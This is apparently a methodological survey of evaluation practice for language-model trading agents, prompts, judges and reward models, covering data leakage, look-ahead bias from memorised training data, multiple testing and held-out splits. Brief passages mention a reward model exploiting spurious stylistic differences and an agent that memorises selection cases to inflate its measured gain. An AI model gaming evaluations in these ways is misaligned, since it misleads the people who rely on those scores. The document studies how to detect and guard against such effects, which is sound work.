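*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes about two dozen campaigns on a different system. The language model states each rule in a fixed format and can't write code. A rule has to pass a discovery period and a validation period before the system tests it on a final period, which the system opens only once. Some campaigns tested fixed lists of rules instead of a language model's proposals.

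One rule sold same-day-expiry options on a technology index fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the discovery period, 3.34 in validation and 0.26 in the final six months. The language model found the rule on its thirteenth run, so if the earlier runs used the same validation months, the validation score was probably inflated too. Bad luck may also have contributed to the drop, because a Sharpe ratio based on six months of returns is very noisy.

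Zhang's checks also missed leakage. Of 138 hypotheses about bitcoin contracts, the only one to pass used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict. In a test of 232 daily rules on exchange-traded funds, the four that passed discovery included rules that bought after a 20-day fall and rules that bought after a 20-day rise. Holding the funds was profitable throughout that period, so the rules' signals added nothing.

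Zhang counts two results as survivors. The first is that shares with more of their trading away from public exchanges tend to have lower returns afterwards. The second is that the day's losers recovered after market-wide crashes. It came from a campaign in which Zhang had expected shares that jumped or fell on their own to keep moving in the same direction. Because Zhang had not predicted the second result, it needs a test on new data more than the first does.

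### Published strategies over twenty years

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested FinMem and FinAgent, two published systems that use a language model to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. Their developers had tested each system for six months, FinMem on five shares and FinAgent on six.

The FinMem paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla. Over six months, that is about 1.9 standard errors above zero, and Tesla was the best of the four shares that Li and colleagues rechecked. When they reran FinMem on Tesla over the same dates, they got 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Differences in language model and trading costs may explain part of the gap.

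They then tested both systems on data from 2004 to 2024, using several methods to choose the shares and including companies that had since left the stock market. The table shows average Sharpe ratios for two of those methods.

| Shares chosen | Number of shares | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| By past returns | 84 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

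Buying and holding had the higher ratio in both cases. On the shares chosen by past returns, FinAgent earned more on average than buying and holding (14.0% a year compared with 9.9%), possibly because of a few very large gains.

The language models' training data probably covered much of this period. That should have helped FinMem and FinAgent, which makes their poor results more convincing.

### What the language model remembers

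Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this advantage parametric look-ahead bias. A model trained in 2024 may have memorized how Nvidia's shares moved in 2018. Checking the data supplied to the model won't reveal the leak, because the information is in the model's weights. Gençay's list of approved features doesn't fully prevent the leak, since a model may also have memorized which kinds of strategy did well in the held-out years.

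To reduce the bias, Li and colleagues run the model on two prompts at once. One contains the financial data, and the other asks the model to recall what happened. At each word, the scores for the possible next words become

(1 + α) · (scores with the data) − α · (scores from memory),

where α is larger when the model is unusually confident about that company on that date.

With the model Qwen2.5-14B, the method lowered the final value of simulated investments in five large technology companies over 2010–2020 by 45% on average. In 2025, after the model's training had ended, it raised the final value by 2% on average. This fits the explanation that memory had inflated the earlier results, but the method is designed to do little when the model isn't confident, so the small change in 2025 is partly due to that design.

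For all five companies, Qwen2.5-14B ended 2020 with less money than an investor who held the shares, even before the correction. The correction may therefore have lowered the results partly by keeping the model out of rising shares. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of memory exactly. Testing only on dates after training ends avoids this problem but leaves a record too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely.

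### An audit of 91 papers

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) counts how often papers on language-model trading guard against these problems. It covers 91 of the 233 papers in a curated collection. Zhang, who sells research tools in this area, fixed the list of papers, the coding rules, the analysis and five predictions before coding any of the papers.

Language models coded the papers. They had to support each answer with a quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the paper. In a blind second coding of 18 papers, agreement ranged from 89% to 100%, depending on the question. Both coders were language models, so they may sometimes have agreed because they made the same mistake.

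The percentages describe Zhang's collection and may not hold for the whole field. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) has the same limitation, because its 18 papers came from exploratory reading. Of Zhang's 91 papers, 75 contained a trading test, and the median test covered 12 months.

| What the paper does | Share of the 75 papers |
|---|---|
| Deducts some trading costs | 49% |
| Models costs from data | 9% |
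| Controls for look-ahead through training data | 28% |
| Reports a trial count or a result adjusted for it | 40% |
| The same, leaving out counts of repeated runs | 23% |
| Deducts costs, controls look-ahead and reports a trial count | 7% |

The drop from 40% to 23% matters because 13 papers reported only the number of random seeds used for one configuration. Repeated runs show how much the results vary, but the number of runs can't correct for a search across many strategies.

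Zhang also reports that 98% of the 51 papers whose tests may overlap with the model's training data don't control for look-ahead. That figure was almost certain to be high, because the most common control is to test after the training cutoff, and the 51 exclude papers known to do so. The 28% in the table is therefore more informative.

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) coded all 114 eligible studies of self-improving AI systems found by a reproducible search. Of the 90 that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 60% tested the result on tasks not used in selection, and 22% tested two or more reruns of the whole process. When a person independently coded a random sample, the shares were 45% and 14%, so the main figures may be somewhat too high.

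The 60% can't be compared directly with Zhang's 23%, because the first figure concerns fresh test tasks and the second concerns reporting the search. The audits can be compared more closely on repeated runs, which were uncommon in both. Of Zhang's 75 papers, 13 (17%) gave counts of repeated runs.

### From missing safeguards to true performance

An audit of reporting can show that half the papers deduct no trading costs, but not how much those costs would change the results. If replacing an entire portfolio costs 0.1% of its value, a strategy that does so every day loses about 25% a year to trading costs, while one that does so every month loses about 1.2%. Zhang's audit would give papers on these two strategies the same code if neither deducted the costs.

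Reporting a safeguard doesn't prove a result is sound, either. Gençay's leaky strategy was evaluated with realistic trading costs and an adjusted Sharpe ratio, so it would have scored well on both of those questions.

Zhang predicted that papers with shorter tests would report higher Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers stated a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion. Among them, the rank correlation between the ratio and the length of the test was −0.10. With so few papers, it would have to be about −0.48 or lower to be significant at the 5% level.

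Even a strong correlation would describe only the reported ratios. To estimate the true ratios, researchers would have to run a random sample of the audited strategies on later data and, for each safeguard, compare the strategies whose papers reported it with those whose papers didn't. Li and colleagues retested only two systems, too few for that comparison.

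## How to hold data back

The safeguards that Zhang looked for in trading papers require data, labels or time, and a team with few labelled cases can't use all of them. How useful each one is depends mainly on how many cases the team has, how closely related the cases are, and whether they come in time order.

### Fitting, choosing and one final estimate

A team should divide its cases into training, selection and held-out sets before it starts, and use the held-out set only once, to score the chosen rule and the rule it would replace.

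Each case held out leaves one fewer for fitting or choosing. Suppose a team has 400 labelled cases for comparing the 16 prompts in the earlier example, whose true accuracies average around 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Cases for choosing | Held-out cases | Winner's expected true lead | Standard error of its held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 2.5 | no estimate |
| 300 | 100 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
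| 200 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Holding back 100 cases lowers real quality by about 0.2 points. The loss is larger if a flexible model has to learn from the cases and is still improving quickly as it sees more. The team can recover much of the loss by refitting the chosen rule on all 400 cases after the final test. The refitted rule will usually be at least as good as the tested one, but nobody has checked it, and the old held-out cases can't test the next rule. With very few cases, the team can use nested cross-validation, which uses every case for both fitting and testing but takes more computing.

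A researcher can try 200 rules on the first 80% of a record and test only the best one on the last 20%. If the researcher has not seen that last 20%, the winner's score on it is unbiased, however many rules were tried. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter on trading research, is wrong in this case to object that the split only moves the problem instead of solving it. The chapter's stronger objections are that researchers already know roughly what markets did in the held-out years, and that a different held-out period might give a very different answer.

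### How many held-out cases to use

Hu and Tang give the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two rules tested on the same n cases as √(v/n). Here v is the share of cases on which exactly one rule is right, minus the square of the true difference in accuracy. The square is usually tiny, so v is roughly equal to that share. In their experiments, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the matching formula for planning a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level,

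n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ² ≈ 7.8 · v / δ².

With v = 0.1, the two formulas give:

| Held-out cases | Standard error (points) | Difference detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| 250 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Testing both rules on the same cases saves a lot of labelling. If each rule had its own 1,000 cases and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points instead of 1.0. A team can save more by running both rules on unlabelled cases and labelling only those where the answers differ, since identical answers are either both right or both wrong. If a tenth of the answers differ, a test on 1,000 cases needs about 100 labels. Those labels are enough to measure the difference in accuracy between the rules, but not the accuracy of either.

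Detecting a small lead can require an impractically large test. Li and colleagues, who built reward models for images and text, estimate that distinguishing their largest model's performance from GPT-4o's would take 13 times as many pairs on one benchmark and 3.5 times as many on another.

If a model's answers vary from one run to the next, averaging several answers to each question also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, it would be 4.2 points with 1,980 questions answered once each. Repeated answers therefore make sense mainly when questions are scarcer than computing time. Miller advises against making the answers less random just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more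 between questions.

### Cases that belong together

The sample size in these formulas is the number of independent cases, but many test sets contain groups of related ones. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when allowing for shared passages. DROP therefore gives about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. The same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, but raised it by only 10% on the RACE-H test.

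If each group has m cases and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for the same number of independent cases. With ten medical notes per consultation and ρ = 0.3, 500 notes give an average about as precise as 135 independent notes would. Adding notes from the same consultations improves precision much less than adding notes from new ones.

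*evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles both paired and grouped comparisons. Ignoring the structure of the data can make results look more precise than they are. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Reaching the reported precision would take about three to six times as many cases.

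Related cases also have to stay on the same side of the split, and cases with different identification numbers can still have the same content. After their experiments, Hu and Tang found 12 question texts that appeared both in their 600 held-out cases and in the pool for selection and feedback. Of their 144 main runs on that task, 58 had used at least one of those questions. Removing the 12 didn't change their main conclusions. Searching for exact duplicates before the first run takes little effort, though it misses reworded copies.

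### Data in time order

A random split of daily prices trains the rule on days after the ones it has to predict. Walk-forward testing avoids this:

1. Fit and choose a rule on, say, the first five years.
2. Record its returns in the sixth year.
3. Add the sixth year to the training data, fit and choose again, and record the returns in the seventh.
4. Continue to the end and join the test years into one record.

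*Backtesting and Validation* recommends reporting the average result, the spread across test periods, the worst period, and whether the chosen settings stay similar across periods. It also treats a training Sharpe ratio more than twice the median test ratio as a possible sign of overfitting. This rule is unreliable over short periods. If a sound strategy's true and training ratios are both 1, its median ratio over five one-year tests will still fall below 0.5 about one time in six.

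A chronological split can leak information from the test period into the training data if outcomes take time to arrive. Suppose a rule predicts the return over the next 20 days, and the test period runs from day 1,001 to day 1,250. The outcome for day 990 depends on prices up to day 1,010, so a training case from day 990 includes prices from the test period. Purging removes such cases, here those from the last 20 days before the test.

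Cross-validation also trains on data from after the test period, so it needs a gap there. If the rule uses a 60-day average, the average on day 1,280 still includes prices from the test period, and the outcomes of the last test cases run to day 1,270. Leaving out about 80 days after the test removes both overlaps. Purging and the gap together remove about 100 days of training data per test block, or 4% of a ten-year record.

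Combinatorial purged cross-validation applies both precautions to many splits. With six blocks of time, the analyst tests on every pair of blocks and trains on the other four, which gives 15 splits. Each block serves as test data five times, so the results can be joined into five complete simulated histories.

The main advantage over walk-forward testing is that every year gets tested. With ten years of data, a walk-forward test that uses the first five years only for training estimates the Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about 0.45, compared with about 0.32 for a test that covers all ten years. The five histories don't reduce this error further, because they all cover the same ten years of market returns. Their spread shows only how much the result depends on the training data.

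The disadvantage of cross-validation is that it fits the rule to data from after the test period. If a pattern is fading as traders copy it, cross-validation overstates what the rule will earn next, because it averages in the early years when the pattern was strong. Walk-forward testing puts more weight on recent years and uses only what a trader could have known at the time. A comparison of the two methods on simulated prices can therefore favour either one, depending on whether the simulated patterns last. Neither method protects against adaptive reuse, and the chapter warns that a researcher who keeps revising a rule after each walk-forward test will overfit to those results too.

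### A protocol for backtests

*A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2019) gives a checklist with seven headings: the reason for the research, multiple testing, the choice of data, cross-validation, changes in the market, complexity, and research culture.

One illustrative strategy buys New York shares with S as the third letter of their ticker symbol and bets against those with U. It earned nearly 6% a year more than its risk would explain, and did even better in 1989–2015 than in 1963–1988. With 26 letters and three positions, there are 1,950 such strategies. If all were useless, about five would still pass a one-sided 5% test in both periods by chance. The second period is a real test only if the researcher chooses one strategy before looking at that period's data.

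Arnott and colleagues therefore want an economic reason for each idea, written down before anyone sees the data. They describe a study by Chordia, Goyal and Saretto that tested 2.1 million strategies against strict thresholds. Seventeen passed, including one that divided a measure of new debt by rent due four years later, and Arnott and colleagues see little economic sense in any of them. Requiring a reason can exclude real patterns, because some have no known explanation. The requirement also gives limited protection, because people can find a plausible story for many false patterns.

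Other rules in the protocol restrict choices that can become extra trials without anyone noticing. Researchers should fix the dates, the treatment of extreme values and any rescaling of the data before they begin. If a model works on data from 1970 but not from 1960, they should conclude that it doesn't work. They shouldn't keep revising a model until it passes on the held-out period, or adjust a live strategy after a bad run, because these changes tend to fit noise.

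Arnott and colleagues regard live trading as the only true test, because researchers have already lived through the test period. Live trading is slow, since a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about six years to have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test. Newly digitised records, such as company accounts from the 1920s, offer a quicker check, but a weaker one because researchers also know how that history turned out.

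The protocol is expert advice, and Arnott and colleagues don't measure whether teams that follow it get better results. They acknowledge that a researcher could avoid every false discovery by rejecting every strategy, but leave open how to balance the risk of false discoveries against the risk of missing good strategies.

### Held-out pairs for reward models

Annotators often compare several pairs of replies to the same prompt. If some of those pairs are in the training set and others are held out, a reward model can score well on the held-out pairs by memorizing what a good answer to that prompt contains. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in the same split prevents this. Splitting by annotator tests whether the reward model can predict the preferences of people whose judgements it was not trained on.

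Suppose a team holds out 20% of prompts and 20% of annotators, and assigns prompts to annotators at random. This leaves 64% of the pairs for training, and only 4% have both a new prompt and a new annotator. Another 16% have just a new prompt and 16% just a new annotator, so the team can use them to see whether new prompts or new annotators lower accuracy more. If there are 30 annotators, the result for new annotators depends on six people, however many pairs they judged.

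Both replies in a held-out pair should come from the current policy. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs in which a person had written the preferred caption and the policy had written the rejected one. The model scored 36% on a benchmark, worse than guessing, and tended to pick captions that described things that were not in the image. They explain that a reward model learns every difference between the two sources, including length and style. A model that relied on those differences would also score well on held-out pairs built the same way, so testing on them would not reveal the fault.

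A direct test of a reward model is to have the policy write 16 replies to each of 200 new prompts, then ask people to compare the reply the reward model scores highest with one picked at random. If the reward model is useless, its choice will win half the time on average, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If its choice truly wins 60% of the time, the test will detect this about 80% of the time.

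Optimisation changes the policy's replies, so the team needs new pairs and labels after each round, which in this example means another 200 comparisons. The team can then add the old held-out pairs to the training set.

A judge model not used in training can check the result more cheaply than people can. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited reward models to depend less on features such as length and confidence. They set the strength of each edit on a separate validation split, allowing only a limited loss of accuracy. They then used an original and an edited reward model to select replies and train policies, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. Replies obtained with the edited model were less wordy, less flattering and similar in quality.

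People should still check a sample, because the second judge may share the reward model's faults. If the team uses the second judge to choose among versions of the policy, that judge becomes another proxy.

A small test can miss a large drop in quality, so a non-significant difference isn't enough to show that quality hasn't dropped. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes in advance how large a difference would matter. If that limit is 3 points, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie between −3 and 3. The study also compares two samples from one model to check whether the procedure finds differences where none exist.

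### Calibrating judges and thresholds

A tuned judge needs a labelled set that played no part in choosing its prompt or threshold. From these cases, the team estimates the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags, t, and the share of faultless outputs that it flags, f. If the judge flags a share p of a new batch, the corrected share of faulty outputs is

(p − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a judge flags 20% of 2,000 medical notes. On 400 other notes that people have labelled, it flags 80% of the 200 faulty ones and 10% of the 200 faultless ones. The corrected estimate of the share of faulty notes among the 2,000 is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 14.3%.

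An interval based only on the 2,000 notes would extend about 2 points on each side. With the uncertainty in t and f included, the 95% interval runs from about 8.5% to 20%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the estimate of f, so labelling more faultless notes narrows the interval much more than judging a larger batch.

The correction fails when the judge flags good and bad outputs at nearly the same rate. The prompt that Fox and colleagues selected flagged 22% of faultless notes and 23% of notes with omissions. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, about 0.01, so a one-point change in the flagged share moves the corrected rate by about 100 points.

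Even with a good judge, calibration can give a less precise estimate than labelling the batch directly. If people had labelled 400 notes drawn at random from the batch, the standard error would have been 1.8 points instead of 3.0. Using the judge requires fewer labels when the same calibration serves many batches, but its error rates may change when the notes change, and are especially likely to change after someone optimises a policy against it.

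Checking a limit on false alarms also requires enough faultless cases. In Fox and colleagues' selection pool, the judge flagged 2 of 22 faultless notes. Even ignoring selection bias, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 29%. If the true rate is 5%, a test needs about 180 faultless notes to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 10%.

### Trial logs, plans and looks

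A trial log records every candidate that a person or program scored, including the failures, with the date, the change made, the cases used and the result on each case. Others can use the results by case to calculate v, estimate how much the candidates overlap, or run a test such as White's Reality Check. Software can write the log automatically, so keeping one mainly requires storage space.

The log also records the number of trials, which is needed to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. *Backtesting and Validation* simulates 200 strategies with no skill. When the best one was judged as the only strategy tried, the estimated probability that its true Sharpe ratio was above zero was 98.8%. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, which accounts for all 200 trials, was 49.3%.

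The number of tests a researcher ran can understate how widely they searched. If someone has 20 variables and tries two combinations of them, Arnott and colleagues would count all 190 possible pairs, because the researcher could have tried any of them. Similarly, someone who plans to test 20 variables and stops when the first one works has been lucky with the order, so the log should begin with the full list of variables.

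A team that wants to check candidates against its held-out set more than once can set a limit in advance. Suppose it allows ten looks, learns only whether each candidate passed, and stops at the first pass. Any earlier results must all have been fails, so they can't affect which candidate the team tries next. The team can then divide its 5% risk of error by ten. This widens its intervals from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors on each side, and restoring the original width takes about twice as many cases. This correction doesn't work if the team sees exact scores. The Ladder and the reusable holdout are designed for longer searches.

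A written plan fixes the comparison, the number of cases, the measure of success and the decision that will follow each result. The chapter suggests moving a strategy to simulated live trading if its probability of backtest overfitting is below 20% and its deflated Sharpe ratio is above 95%. It suggests discarding the strategy if the probability of overfitting is above 40% or the deflated Sharpe ratio is below 70%. These limits are conventions, so they are useful mainly because they are set before anyone sees the result.

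Plans usually change, and readers can judge the changes only if they know about them. Hu and Tang disclose that they wrote their analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished. They also replaced a planned statistical test with a simpler one and reported the results of both, which led to the same conclusion.

A report of a selected rule should therefore include:

- the number of cases and independent groups in each part of the data, and how the team divided them
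- the number of candidates tried, and how the search ended
- the gain on the selection set and the gain on held-out cases, each with its standard error
- the number of looks at the held-out set
- any departure from the plan

A team that uses a public benchmark to make a choice should report that benchmark as selection data. Li and colleagues did this with the benchmark they used to choose which layer of a model to read, and they used two other benchmarks to show that the choice generalized.

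### When the held-out set would be small

Some teams skip the held-out set because they think a small one is too noisy to justify the loss of data, and for a single estimate they can be right. In the example with 16 prompts, if all 400 cases are used for selection, the winner's score is typically off by about 3 points, mostly because it is too high. A score from 100 held-out cases is typically off by 4 points, and about 180 are needed to match the accuracy of the selection score. Hu and Tang likewise found that their 64-case check was less accurate than the selection score when the selection set had 256 cases.

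Even a few held-out cases can help when the selection set is small. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection cases, checking the gain on 16 unused cases cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 10.7. With 32 unused cases the error fell to 7.7 points, and with 128 it fell to 4.4.

Held-out errors also tend to cancel out over many decisions, while selection bias doesn't. If a company makes 50 choices like the one among 16 prompts, the average of 50 independent held-out scores will typically be off by about 0.6 points, but the average selection score will still be about 2.5 points too high.

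The calculation for the 16 prompts also assumes that selection luck is the only problem. If an agent has memorised the answers to the selection cases, the false gain can be tens of points, which would show up on even 64 new cases. A team can reasonably use all 400 cases to choose if it has ruled out memorisation, must pick one of 16 equally costly prompts, and doesn't need to know how good the winner is.
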